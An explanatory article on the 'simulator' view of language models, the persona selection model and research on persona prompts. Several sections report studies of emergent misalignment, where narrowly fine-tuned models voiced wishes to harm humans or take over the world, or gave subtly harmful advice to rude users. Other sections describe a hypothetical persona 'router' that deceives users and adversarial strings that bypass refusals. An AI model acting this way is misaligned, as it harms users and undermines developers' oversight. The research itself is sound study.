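# Language models as simulators of people: persona prompts, imagined respondents and persuasion

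## Why a text predictor can be described as imitating people

A large language model is a computer program that continues a text, such as a letter, a news report or a conversation, with words that could plausibly follow. Chat products such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. People wrote most of the text these models learned from, so many researchers describe what the models do as imitation. The strong form of this description, the simulator view, holds that a model imitates the writers and characters who could have produced a text and has no single standpoint of its own.

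Users act on this view, knowingly or not, when they tell a chatbot to answer as a tax lawyer, ask it how a town's voters would react to a new parking charge, or flatter it in the hope of a better reply. Some social scientists go further and have models fill in questionnaires in place of people. How well any of this works has to be tested, but the reasons to expect it to work at all come from how developers build the models.

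### Predicting the next word

A model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given the text so far (the context), it computes a probability for each token that could come next, written P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the model again, repeating this until the passage is complete. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the model's task as predicting which tokens are most likely to come next if the context comes from the same distribution as the public text of the internet.

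Developers pre-train a language model by having it predict each token in an enormous collection of documents from the tokens before it. They adjust the model's internal numbers so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. A model with only this training is called a base model. Its average error is lowest when its probabilities match how often people write each continuation. If people follow a certain opening with "yes" seven times in ten and with "no" the other three, the best forecast is 70% "yes" and 30% "no". The scoring gives no extra credit for truth, so if people mostly write a falsehood after a question, the model scores better by giving the falsehood a higher probability than the truth.

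Predicting text well takes more than knowledge of grammar. In *The Persona Selection Model*, a post on Anthropic's alignment research blog, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the example of a text that asks for 347 × 28 and then begins a worked solution. Continuing it reliably requires a procedure for multiplication. They make the same argument about people. To continue a speech by Barack Obama, a language model needs some model of Obama, and to continue a forum thread, it needs to model the participants' aims, tempers and writing habits. If one user in a thread about a new cycle lane has posted four short, angry comments against it, all with the same misspelling, that user's fifth comment will very probably be similar. A model that represented only the average poster would predict it badly.

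In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Jacob Andreas (2022), a computer scientist at MIT, built a small version of this situation in which he could inspect everything. He imagined an encyclopedia written by equal numbers of three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Andreas generated 10,000 articles, each with ten statements by a single author, and trained a small neural network to predict them without labels showing who wrote each one.

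Like the encyclopedia, the network's output contradicted itself as a whole, but each article it generated could be matched to a type of author. Of these articles, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% a B-type author, and the remaining 36% only an O-type author, which is close to the original thirds. A simple classifier that read the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the author's type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for A-type articles, the network produced A-type statements 89% of the time. Nobody had told the network about authorship, but it learned to represent it because doing so helps to predict the next statement. Andreas adds that it makes no sense to ask what such a network believes, since beliefs belong only to the individual authors it models in a given context.

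A toy example shows that this can happen, but evidence from real text is patchier. Andreas cites a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews. One unit in the network indicated with 92% accuracy whether the reviewer was pleased, and setting that unit high or low controlled the sentiment of the reviews the network wrote. He also cites TruthfulQA, a set of questions for which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. Models answered truthfully about 38% of the time with an ordinary prompt, 58% with a prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and below 20% with a prompt full of conspiracy theories. The professor prompt also contained truthful sample answers and a statement of the professor's aims, so this result doesn't show how much the name contributed.

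*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) hypothesizes that truthful writers write in similar ways, and that a model infers from the context which group the writer belongs to and continues the text accordingly. Probes of the model's internal state could predict whether its answer would be truthful before it gave one. The group of truthful writers might still be defined more by surface features of careful prose than by truth.

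Andreas acknowledges that the evidence covers only narrow aspects of belief and intention, all in English, and that the models of 2022 often failed to keep their imagined author consistent. In one of his samples, the narrator says she never ate grilled cheese before her mother died, but also that her mother always made it for her when she was a child.

### Simulators, simulacra and role play

The vocabulary of the simulator view comes from janus, a pseudonymous writer who spent hundreds of hours with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model. The blogger Scott Alexander (2023), in *Janus' simulators*, summarizes janus's 2022 essay *Simulators*, which argues that GPT-3 resembles a law of physics, carrying any situation forward without favoring any outcome. On this view, GPT-3 is not an agent that pursues a goal, a genie that carries out orders or an oracle that answers questions, the three types into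 which AI safety theorists had long sorted future systems. The model is the simulator, and the characters in its text are simulacra. A simulacrum may have goals, expertise or a bad temper, but the simulator will just as readily continue a story in which that character fails, or one with a character who wants the opposite.

On this account, a question such as "does GPT-3 know algebra?" is incomplete unless it specifies which character is doing the algebra. A poor answer may mean that the model lacks the knowledge, or that the text led it to imitate someone who would get the algebra wrong.

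Shanahan and his co-authors brought the idea to a scientific readership in *Role Play with Large Language Models*, released as a preprint in May 2023 and published in *Nature* that November. The paper begins with how a programmer can turn a base model into a chatbot. The programmer places a hidden script before the user's first message, with a description of a helpful assistant and a few lines of sample dialogue. The most likely continuation is then whatever such a character would reply. The conversation adds to the script as it grows and can overwrite it, so a user may steer the character far from the one the designers intended.

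Shanahan and colleagues think comparing a language model to an actor is misleading because an actor studies one part beforehand. They prefer a comparison to improvised theatre, and illustrate the difference with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, questions it, then gives up and asks for the answer. The chatbot names an object that fits all its replies. If the user regenerates that last message, it sometimes names a different object that fits equally well. The chatbot had not chosen an object at the start, and each reply narrowed the range of objects consistent with the conversation. They argue that the model similarly keeps many possible roles open (a "superposition of simulacra") and the text gradually rules some out. They note an exception for systems that write private notes before replying, which can record an object there and stick to it. Such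 systems have since become common.

The same account covers some factual errors. Suppose a model was trained before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup and now names France, the 2018 winners, as champions. It is imitating a well-informed person in 2018, who would have given the same answer.

These authors make different claims. Andreas claims that the network contains partial representations of an author and that these affect what it writes, and experiments can provide direct evidence about that. Shanahan and colleagues decline to say whether a model represents simulacra at all, and offer a way of talking about chatbots without crediting them with human minds. They also go furthest in denying that there is any real speaker behind the characters, writing that "it is role-play all the way down". One can accept Andreas's findings and still reject that last claim.

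### The mixture of writers

The idea fits into one line of probability:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(writer | prompt) × P(answer | writer, prompt)

The probability that a language model gives a particular answer can be described as a sum over every writer who might have produced the text. Each term is the probability that this is the writer, given the prompt, multiplied by the probability that such a writer would give the answer. Wolf and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a mixture of this sort. *PICLe* (2024), which proposes a method for drawing a chosen persona out of a model, uses the same sum with personas in place of writers. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorization in language models, gives each author in the training data a separate term and suggests that a prompt such as "Answer in the style of [NAME]" might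 be enough to isolate one of them.

Take an invented case. A medical question stands alone in the prompt. Of the writers likely to answer it, 80% are casual posters, who are right half the time, and 20% are experts, who are right 90% of the time. The model's accuracy is then

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58, or 58%.

Now the user adds some wording that makes experts likelier, so that they account for 70% of the weight:

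0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.78, or 78%.

The model has learned nothing in between, so the extra 20 points come entirely from a change in whom it imitates. Even a prompt that left only experts would raise accuracy to just 90%.

By Bayes' rule, to raise the probability of an expert from 20% to 70% (from odds of 1 to 4 to odds of 7 to 3), the user needs to add wording that is a little over nine times as likely in expert text as in casual text. Two independent phrases, each three times as likely in expert text, would raise the probability to 69%, and four would raise it to 95%. Wolf and colleagues prove more generally that, in a mixture of two components, the model's further output converges on what one component alone would produce when the prompt is much more likely under that component than under the other.

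The formula is the law of total probability, so it holds for any list of writers. Whether a trained network behaves as though it kept such weights and updated them with the evidence is an empirical question. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) looks for the weights directly. The study gave chat models a list of first-person statements from one persona and asked for another statement. It measured how strongly the models' internal state pointed towards each of several personas, and whether it moved towards the right one as the list grew. In a Llama model, the gap between the right persona and the others was widest at the sixth layer.

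The example would also fail if the model's imitations of experts and casual posters differed only in tone, not in accuracy. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026), a study of models trained on problems whose answers a program can check, uses a similar sum over styles of response. In that sum, a persona prompt can influence the reasoning only by changing the style, and how well a given style solves the problem does not depend on the prompt. If every style does equally well, the prompt changes the style but not the score. In the example, if both groups had an accuracy of 60%, any choice of weights would yield 60%.

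### What post-training adds

Few people now use base models. A hidden script can make a base model work as a rough assistant (Marks and colleagues mention one made of fourteen sample conversations), but companies add a second phase of training, called post-training. They feed the model dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant, score the Assistant's replies, and adjust the model to make helpful and accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely. One common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), bases the scores on people's judgements. In the formula, most of the weight is now on a single writer before the user types anything. According to the persona selection model, that writer is itself a character from pre-training, but this is disputed.

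Post-training also changes how well a model predicts text. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) compared RLHF models with their base models and found the RLHF models consistently worse at predicting ordinary text in a range of domains. Further training on prediction did not close the gap. This matters for the simulator view because its founding texts are mainly about base models, and Shanahan and colleagues explicitly focus on them. Someone who asks a chatbot to imitate a pensioner or a physicist is relying on an ability that the model gained in pre-training and partly lost in later training.

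### Being a person and describing one

Alexander retells a story from janus's essay about a user who asked the model a question and got a dumb answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer it and got a smart one. Alexander's explanation is that the model was completing a text that contained the question rather than trying to answer it, and the second prompt turned that text into one about a very clever machine. In the formula, this shifts weight to better writers. But this is a single anecdote, and because a model picks its words at random, asking the original question again might also have produced a better answer.

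The story also blurs the difference between two kinds of prompt. A persona prompt gives the model an identity, as in "You are a nurse aged 50. Should hospitals ban visitors at night?" With an imagined-respondent prompt, the user asks what some other person would say, as in "What would a nurse aged 50 say about banning visitors at night?" Alexander's version of the clever-AI prompt is the second kind, but in the user's own words, the instruction was to simulate a supersmart version of itself, which is much closer to a persona prompt. *Role-Play Zero-Shot Prompting with Large Language Models for Open-Domain Human-Machine Conversation* (2024) similarly distinguishes a task in which the model plays a character from one in which it talks about a character.

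On the simulator view, the two prompts lead the model to imitate different writers. After the persona prompt, the most likely writer of the next sentence is a nurse. After the imagined-respondent prompt, it is someone who writes about nurses, perhaps a journalist or a hospital manager, so the answer reflects that person's idea of what nurses think. If outsiders exaggerate how much nurses agree with one another, answers to the second prompt should do the same. Answers to the first might not, if the training text includes enough writing by nurses who mention being nurses. For many kinds of people, the training text may include far more writing about them than by them.

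The view makes predictions that experiments can contradict. Naming a writer in the prompt should change the answer wherever writers of that sort differ from the default, and in the same direction. Social pressure should also change the answer. If people in novels, forums and transcripts comply more often when a request has an authority behind it, or when they have already agreed to something smaller, then the same cues should make compliance a more likely continuation. This change comes through the formula's second factor, because the same writer answers differently under pressure. A model that ignored such cues would be evidence against the view. A model that responded to them would support it only if the cue itself caused the response, since a prompt with an appeal to authority is usually also longer and more formal than one without. A fair test therefore needs a control prompt that matches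 the original in length, tone and context but lacks the cue.

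## Is the Assistant itself an imitated character?

The Assistant's origin matters to anyone who relies on the simulator view. If the Assistant is a character drawn from human writing, its preferences and weaknesses should resemble those of people, or of the robots and computers in human stories. Knowledge of people may be less useful for predicting them if post-training builds something new.

Marks and colleagues think the Assistant is an imitated character. Under their persona selection model, a language model learns during pre-training to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters, and both real and invented AI systems. Post-training then refines the model's picture of one persona, the Assistant, and chatbot users mainly interact with that character. From this, they derive a way to predict the effects of further training, which is to ask what sort of character would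 give the reply in a training example to the message in it. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character everywhere, including on subjects the example doesn't cover.

### What narrow training does to the character

The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues. They further trained (fine-tuned) well-behaved chat models on programming tasks in which the Assistant's code contained security holes. The models then gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming, and some expressed a wish to harm humans or take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment ("misaligned" means at odds with what the developers intended). *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in an open coding model from the Qwen family. It did not appear when the code was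 secure, or when the training examples presented the insecure code as educational.

The persona selection model explains both results. Someone who slips security holes into code unasked is probably not a competent and well-meaning assistant, and may be malicious, whereas someone who writes insecure code because a teacher asked for it is just being helpful. Developers use the same idea in inoculation prompting. They rewrite the user's message in the training data to ask for the unwanted behavior, so that the behavior is no longer evidence that the Assistant has a bad character. In a related experiment, researchers trained a model to use archaic bird names, and it began to answer as if it were living in the 19th century, for example by giving the number of US states as 38.

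In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's share of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7% after researchers trained it on risky financial advice.

A skeptic can object that careless programmers write far more insecure code than hostile ones do, so the rule seems to predict a careless Assistant. Defenders of the hypothesis could also have claimed success if the models had stayed friendly. But the uniformity of the training data weakens the objection. Suppose there are 99 careless programmers for every hostile one, and that careless programmers leave a security hole in half of their snippets while hostile ones leave one in every snippet. One insecure snippet raises the odds of a hostile author only from 1:99 to 2:99. Ten in a row multiply the odds by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which makes a hostile author about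 ten times as likely as a careless one.

This arithmetic also predicts more hostility than was observed. After thousands of such snippets, a hostile author would be nearly certain and the model should be hostile almost every time, but the Llama model misbehaved in about four answers out of ten. Marks and colleagues consider the idea that fine-tuning amounts to updating on evidence somewhat too strong. The bird names support their hypothesis better, because it is hard to see how the opposite result could have counted in its favor.

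Newer work is divided. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' internal states on test questions before any narrow training and used them to predict how well aligned the answers would be afterwards. This worked even with the internal states of the pre-trained model, as one would expect if narrow training draws on something already there.

Some of the findings reviewed in *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) fit the persona explanation less well. Jørgenvåg and colleagues produced emergent misalignment by reinforcement learning with rewards that involved no harmful content, so it is unclear what villainous character the training could have evoked. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculation prompting hides the misalignment on general test questions but leaves it intact on prompts that resemble the training data. If asking for bad code made writing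 it innocent obedience, no misalignment should have remained. Soligo and colleagues argue that a network learns the broad change because it is easier to learn than the narrow one. Both explanations could be true, since a villainous character learned in pre-training may make the broad change easier.

### Characters inside the network

If training on bad code makes a model play a villain, there should be some trace of that character inside the network. As a network processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, and a trait such as sarcasm often corresponds to a particular pattern in them. Researchers test whether a pattern affects what the model writes by adding it to the activations, or removing it, as the model is writing, a technique called steering.

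Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI did this with versions of GPT-4o that had become misaligned through narrow training. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into separate features, to find features that had become more active. The feature that most strongly controlled the bad behavior was one they named the "toxic persona" feature. Steering with it could increase or suppress misaligned answers. In pre-training documents, the same feature responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, so the narrow training had apparently made more active something the network already used for writing villains.

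Runjin Chen and colleagues found such patterns, which they call persona vectors, for traits including evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Adding a vector to the activations produced the trait. The activations also moved along the vector when a prompt called for the trait or contained examples of it, and when training data encouraged it. Training a model on flattery therefore has partly the same effect inside the network as telling it to flatter. This is good evidence that fine-tuning can select a character in much the way a prompt does.

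Christina Lu and colleagues looked for the Assistant among the roles a model can play. They found a direction in the activations, which they called the Assistant Axis, with the Assistant at one extreme and helpful human professionals close by. Steering a model away from the Assistant end made it respond as if it were not an AI. Emotional conversations sometimes moved it the same way without steering. The same axis exists in base models, where it seems to represent human characters who resemble the Assistant. Post-training cannot have created the axis there, but it need not come only from human characters, because recent pre-training text also contains a lot of writing by and about chatbots.

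All this shows that the Assistant is made from material the network acquired in pre-training, but it is weaker evidence that the network selected a whole character. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that simple classifiers could read emotional content from the activations of base models as accurately as from those of post-trained models, and takes this as support for the persona selection model. But an entirely new character could also be built from existing features. Marks and colleagues warn that present methods may be better at interpreting reused features than new ones, which would bias the evidence towards their hypothesis. A few features do appear only after post-training (under 1% in one study), and many of them relate to behavior specific to chatbots, such as refusing requests.

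*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes the Assistant as a patchwork of fragments from many speakers' personas. If so, the rule for predicting the effects of training is less reliable. People who use archaic bird names tend to have 19th-century politics, but a character assembled from pieces of many people might have one trait without the other.

### Habits picked up from stories

Researchers can test the link between the Assistant and human characters more directly by changing the characters and seeing whether the Assistant changes too. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories, none about an AI, in which one person asks another for help. In 100 of them, the helper gives good advice until the other person insults him, then starts giving subtly harmful advice while keeping a friendly tone. After this training, the Assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of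 conversations in which the user insulted it, and in none in which the user stayed polite. A version trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice to 0.9% of rude users.

In another experiment with the model Kimi-K2.6, half the stories had a helpful character who started talking about bees when told not to do something. The other half had a dismissive character who talked about crows. The researchers also ran the experiment with the animals swapped. The Assistant adopted the helpful character's habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10%. When a hidden instruction made the Assistant dismissive, it adopted the dismissive character's habit more often than the helpful character's.

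The researchers then used this to find out what sort of person the network treats as similar to the Assistant. They wrote stories that were identical except for the name of a university on the helper's sweatshirt or coffee cup. Nobody had trained the Assistant to identify as a graduate of any university, but GPT-4.1 picked up the habits of helpers from places like Yale at a rate of 49.6%, compared with 21.7% for helpers from less prestigious universities.

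These results support the idea that the network represents the Assistant as similar to certain kinds of people, but they also complicate the persona selection model. In the training data, the Assistant only wrote stories on request, which reveals very little about its own character. There is also probably no existing type of person who talks about bees when told not to do something. *Story Imprinting* suggests a simpler mechanism, in which the network learns that a certain internal state leads to a certain behavior and repeats the behavior whenever a similar state occurs. Under this mechanism, resemblance between characters still matters, but the network does not have to infer who the Assistant is.

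### What might stand behind the Assistant

Even if the Assistant is a character, it may not account for everything a chatbot does. Marks and colleagues set out a range of possibilities without committing to one. At one extreme, the network is like a shoggoth, a monster from horror fiction. It has alien goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask that it could take off. At the other extreme, the network is like an operating system on which the Assistant runs, and all goals belong to the character, as they do in janus's account of GPT-3.

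They also describe a position in between, a simple "router" that chooses which persona should speak. If developers train a model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics, it might learn to play Alice, who knows the results and lies about them. Or it might learn to switch from Alice to Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, whenever the Olympics come up. Bob would tell the truth and Alice would never have to answer, but the chatbot as a whole would deceive its users. Studying the honesty of either character would not reveal this deception.

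A human-like actor might also be playing the Assistant for reasons of its own. Or the network might be generating a story in which the Assistant starts out helpful and later behaves badly, without the Assistant having planned it.

What models write outside conversations is evidence against the shoggoth view, in which the network pursues its own goals while playing the Assistant. When given the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual conversation format, Claude Opus 4.6 continued them as if they were part of a data file. This looked like ordinary text prediction, though a network with its own goals might be expected to pursue them here too.

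### A coin toss on the user's turn

Another of their tests gave a more surprising result. A user writes that a coin toss will decide which of two tasks to request. If it lands heads, the user will ask for the probability of rolling a seven with two dice, and if tails, for a program to poison a city's water supply. The text breaks off just before the user reports the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time, "tails" 1% of the time, and other wording the rest of the time. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the dice problem had been one of the model's most preferred tasks and the poisoning program one of its least preferred. The model leaned towards the preferred task across 50 variants of the prompt, which used different tasks and swapped heads and tails. Its base model usually stayed near 50%.

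This is a problem for a pure simulator account because the next word is the user's report of a fair coin flip, so a neutral predictor should give even odds whatever the Assistant would prefer. Post-training typically adjusts only the Assistant's words, so it didn't directly teach the model how users' coin flips turn out.

Marks and colleagues offer several explanations for the coin-toss result. The network may have acquired the Assistant's preferences, or it may have learned to expect stories to turn out as the Assistant would prefer. The Assistant's traits may also leak into everything the network writes, which would be consistent with a looser version of the operating-system view. Such leakage should make post-trained models worse at playing villains, and tests of role play have found this weakness. The coin toss shows that post-training changes more than what the Assistant says, but it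 doesn't settle which explanation is right.

The original result concerned a single company's model. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026) repeated the test on openly available Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, using 10 harmless and 10 harmful tasks. The study varied the order of the tasks and which side of the coin each was assigned, so that a bias towards the word "heads" would cancel out. Base models again gave the harmless side close to 50%. Most of the post-trained models favoured the harmless task, and this tendency generally grew with model size. Gemma gave the harmless side about 63% at 12 billion parameters and 79% at 27 billion, although a smaller version slightly favoured the harmful side.

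Nguyen could also trace when the lean appeared, because OLMo's developers publish copies of the model from each stage of training. The lean appeared when they began to train the model on pairs of replies, with one reply in each pair marked as better. A sister model, trained on pairs ranked by the quality of reasoning instead of the Assistant's conduct, did not develop the lean.

Nguyen then tested models that had become misaligned through narrow training. A small Llama model had assigned the harmless task a probability of about 54%. After training on risky financial advice, it assigned that task about 42%, and so favored the harmful one. The users in the training data had made only ordinary requests, so the model had no new reason to expect malicious users. Ordinary safety training would, if anything, have taught it to expect more harmful requests, because it includes many for the Assistant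 to refuse. Which task the model favors therefore seems to depend on the Assistant's character rather than on what the model expects of users. Nguyen leaves open whether that character affects how the model predicts the rest of the text or whether post-training has given the predictor itself a preference.

Preferences can also distort choices on the Assistant's own turn. *Value Leakage* (2026) describes a model that was told to pick activities at random and ignore its preferences, but still leaned towards the activities it preferred. The correlation between preference and choice was 0.53 when the model could base its choice on a computer's clock, because it often decided how to use the time only after seeing it. With a tool that tossed a fair coin, the correlation fell to 0.14. The simulator view can account for this bias because the Assistant is the one choosing, whereas in the earlier coin-toss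 test one character's preference affects what happens to another.

### Mistakes no person would make

Some chatbot errors look very human. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. OpenAI's o3 has claimed to run code on its own MacBook. Marks and colleagues count such cases as evidence for their hypothesis, since a model drawing on human characters might well describe the Assistant as having a body and a laptop.

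They do not count errors that a person would be unlikely to make as evidence against the view that the Assistant is an imitated character. For example, chatbots have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 and miscounted the letter R in "strawberry". The authors compare such errors to a character in a story saying that water boils at 50°C. Whether the writer wanted the character to be wrong or didn't know better, the line is an attempt to portray the character, unless the number serves another purpose, such as sending readers a secret message. They argue that the network is likewise trying to portray a competent Assistant but isn't always able to.

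The network may plausibly be unable to count the letters in "strawberry", because models process tokens and not letters. If so, tests should show the mistake whichever character is speaking, and also in text that is not a conversation.

The explanation is less convincing for Claude Haiku 4.5. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, it worked out in its private notes that this was correct, answered that it was incorrect, and then corrected itself. The authors suggest that the network was combining two incompatible ideas of the Assistant, one who says no to apparent trick questions and one who is good at arithmetic. That may be right, but almost any inconsistency could be attributed to some combination of characters, and a habit of answering "no" left over from training would explain the episode just as well. The authors also treat strings of near-gibberish that make models comply with harmful requests as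 bugs that disrupt the network's portrayal of the Assistant.

Mistakes alone cannot refute the hypothesis as defended in the post, because it predicts human-like intentions but allows for any amount of bad execution. It would count against the hypothesis if the Assistant competently pursued a goal that no plausible character would have, or if fine-tuning reliably changed the Assistant in ways that human habits do not predict. The second is easier to test, provided the researchers write down their prediction first. Nearly all the fine-tuning results in the post were already known when it was written.

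### Playing the Assistant or being it

The philosopher David Chalmers rejects the language of role play. He wrote on Twitter that "Claude doesn't role-play the assistant, it realizes the assistant", and that the two differ even in behavior and function. One way to defend this is to compare the Assistant with an actor. An actor who plays a surgeon cannot perform surgery, and he has his own opinions and plans outside the role. When the Assistant plays a programmer, it writes code that works, and if the operating-system view is right, nobody behind the role has other opinions or plans. A system with all the Assistant's dispositions and no competing ones hardly seems to be pretending.

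Jack Lindsey, a co-author of the persona selection model, replied with a transcript with a speaker labeled John F. Kennedy. Asked when he was born, Kennedy answers 1917. The same network writes his lines and the Assistant's. It would be odd to say that the network realizes Kennedy, and saying that it realizes its own conception of Kennedy sounds much like saying that it role-plays him. Lindsey accepted that post-training might make the Assistant a special case, but he called this an empirical question and said that a lot of evidence pointed the other way.

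*Role-playing vs Self-modelling*, an essay on this exchange, argues that contact with reality distinguishes the two. A simulated Kennedy cannot phone his wife or sign a check, and his fluency in every common programming language doesn't fit the role. An Assistant that describes itself as an AI finds the users, code interpreters and memory files that an AI would expect. A system that learns from the results of its actions will tend towards the more accurate description of itself. Developers can still choose many of the Assistant's traits freely, but only those that contact with reality doesn't settle. The essay predicts that if developers told a model it was Kennedy and trained it at length on programming tasks, they would struggle to produce a system that took itself for a 1960s president. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* similarly argues that a model that keeps encountering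 its own writing will learn to model itself.

One reader of the essay replied that a network could represent the facts accurately and still role-play. It could represent that it is a language model currently playing Kennedy, in which case the programming tasks would confuse Kennedy but not the network. Contact with reality might teach a network what it is without making it identify with the Assistant.

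Lindsey has since offered evidence that the Assistant is at least partly a special case. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) measured how uncertain models were about the next token as they read various texts. They gave five chat models the same 20 prompts and had each model read all the answers. Every model was more certain when reading its own answers than when reading another model's. OLMo's base model showed essentially no such difference. The difference appeared in the first stage of post-training, but only for text in the Assistant's place in a conversation, and later stages extended it to text elsewhere. Ackerman and Panickssery had found something similar by asking models directly. A Llama chat model could reliably tell its own writing from people's, but its base model could not.

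A pure simulator has no reason to treat its own output differently from any other document. The researchers describe the change as a shift from simulating a character to acting as one. But the effect also appeared when they told all five models to be pirates, with each model still most certain when reading its own pirate's answers. In a separate test of one Llama model with eight personas, certainty was highest for the default Assistant. This fits *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper that treats the Assistant as a privileged persona among others. The Assistant's higher certainty may partly reflect familiarity, since post-training gives a model far more practice with the Assistant than with pirates.

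Growing use of reinforcement learning could make the Assistant less of an imitation, because developers reward whatever succeeds, whether or not any person would have done it. As Marks and colleagues point out, networks have learned superhuman chess and Go this way with no human games to copy, so goal-directed behavior can develop without any persona. The more such training a language model receives, the less its behavior may depend on human writing. Critics add that answers depend much less on the exact wording of a prompt than they used to. That is some evidence that models have moved away from raw text prediction, but people can also make sense of a badly worded question, so it doesn't show that the characters have become less human.

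Marks and colleagues expect training to reuse what is already in the network, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones to different uses in different animals. Their impression, which they did not measure, is that their hypothesis was no less useful by the end of 2025, even though post-training grew substantially that year. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then carry them out. The models had stable preferences, which were stronger and more coherent in more capable models. One was a preference for leisure, which their training objectives do not explain but which is easy to explain if the Assistant is modeled on people. However, the study compared models of different ability and did not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

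OLMo's last stage of training is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and the published copies of the model make it possible to study that stage's effects. In the tests by Asvin G. and Lindsey, this stage increased the difference between the model's certainty on its own text and on other models' text. In Nguyen's coin toss, the lean towards the harmless task stayed the same or grew, depending on how the prompt was formatted. In this one family of models, reinforcement learning did not weaken the Assistant's influence on the network.

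## Telling the model that it is an expert

Many users begin a prompt with "Act as a tax lawyer" or "You are a world-class Python developer" in the hope of getting more accurate answers. If a model's output is a mixture of the writers it can imitate, this should work whenever the label shifts weight towards better-informed writers. The companies that make the models also recommend it. Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Playing Pretend*, found the Python developer in OpenAI's developer materials, an "expert AI tax analyst" in Anthropic's documentation, and advice to assign a role in Google's guide to its Vertex AI platform. When they tested such labels on hard factual questions, most made no reliable difference to accuracy.

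### How the advice spread

In *ExpertPrompting* (2023), Benfeng Xu and colleagues had a model describe the ideal person to answer each question and then answer as that person. For a question about the effects of deforestation, that person might be an environmental scientist who specializes in ecosystems. They reported that the method gave the better answer 48.5% of the time. But they judged overall quality, including helpfulness and relevance, so an answer could be rated better without being more correct.

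The idea soon became widely known among users. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) cite a popular Reddit cheat sheet from June 2023 that included "Act as a {role}". By January 2024, the guide *Prompt Design and Engineering* was recommending expert prompts to improve factual accuracy.

There was some evidence for this. In *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023) asked Vicuna-13B, an early open chat model, which answers it would choose on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, if it were an expert. It scored highest as an expert in the question's own subject, lower as an expert in a neighboring subject and lowest as an expert in an unrelated one. However, the neutral personas were people such as "a student" or "an average person", which may also have lowered the score. The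 experiment shows that a persona can affect accuracy, but not that an expert persona makes the model more accurate than no persona.

Larger tests with that comparison were discouraging. Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tried 162 roles, from lawyer to mother, on 2,410 MMLU questions and four families of open models. No role did significantly better than asking the question without one, and some did worse. Choosing the best role for each question after the fact raised accuracy considerably, but with 162 attempts at a four-option question, at least one will often be right by luck. Methods for choosing the role in advance often did no better than picking one at random. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) tried to reproduce the benefit of expert prompting on reasoning problems and found an average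 gain of 1%, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21).

Models do respond to the label, but it doesn't reliably improve their results. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2024) compared 162 personas with 30 rewordings of "a helpful assistant" and found that the personas changed the results more than the rewordings did in all seven models. In the 2025 study of nine open models and 27 tasks by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, expert labels helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. Llama-3.1-70B did best, with fairly specialized expert labels improving its accuracy on 37% of tasks and reducing it on none. Very specialized expert labels reduced Gemma-2-27B's accuracy on 22% of tasks, twice as many as they improved.

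### Six models and 498 hard questions

Basil and colleagues at the Wharton School's Generative AI Labs used questions hard enough to leave room for improvement. They took all 198 questions from GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level multiple-choice test in biology, physics and chemistry. People with a PhD in the relevant field get about 65% of these right, and skilled outsiders with full web access get 34%. They also used 300 engineering, law and chemistry questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question.

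The six models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each answered with no persona, as a world-class expert in one of eight fields, and as three people who should know very little: a layperson "with no special training in this subject", a young child who sometimes mixes things up, and a four-year-old "who thinks the moon is made of cheese". Because a model can answer the same question differently, the researchers asked each question 25 times under each prompt. That gave 4,950 answers per prompt for each model on GPQA Diamond and 7,500 on MMLU-Pro.

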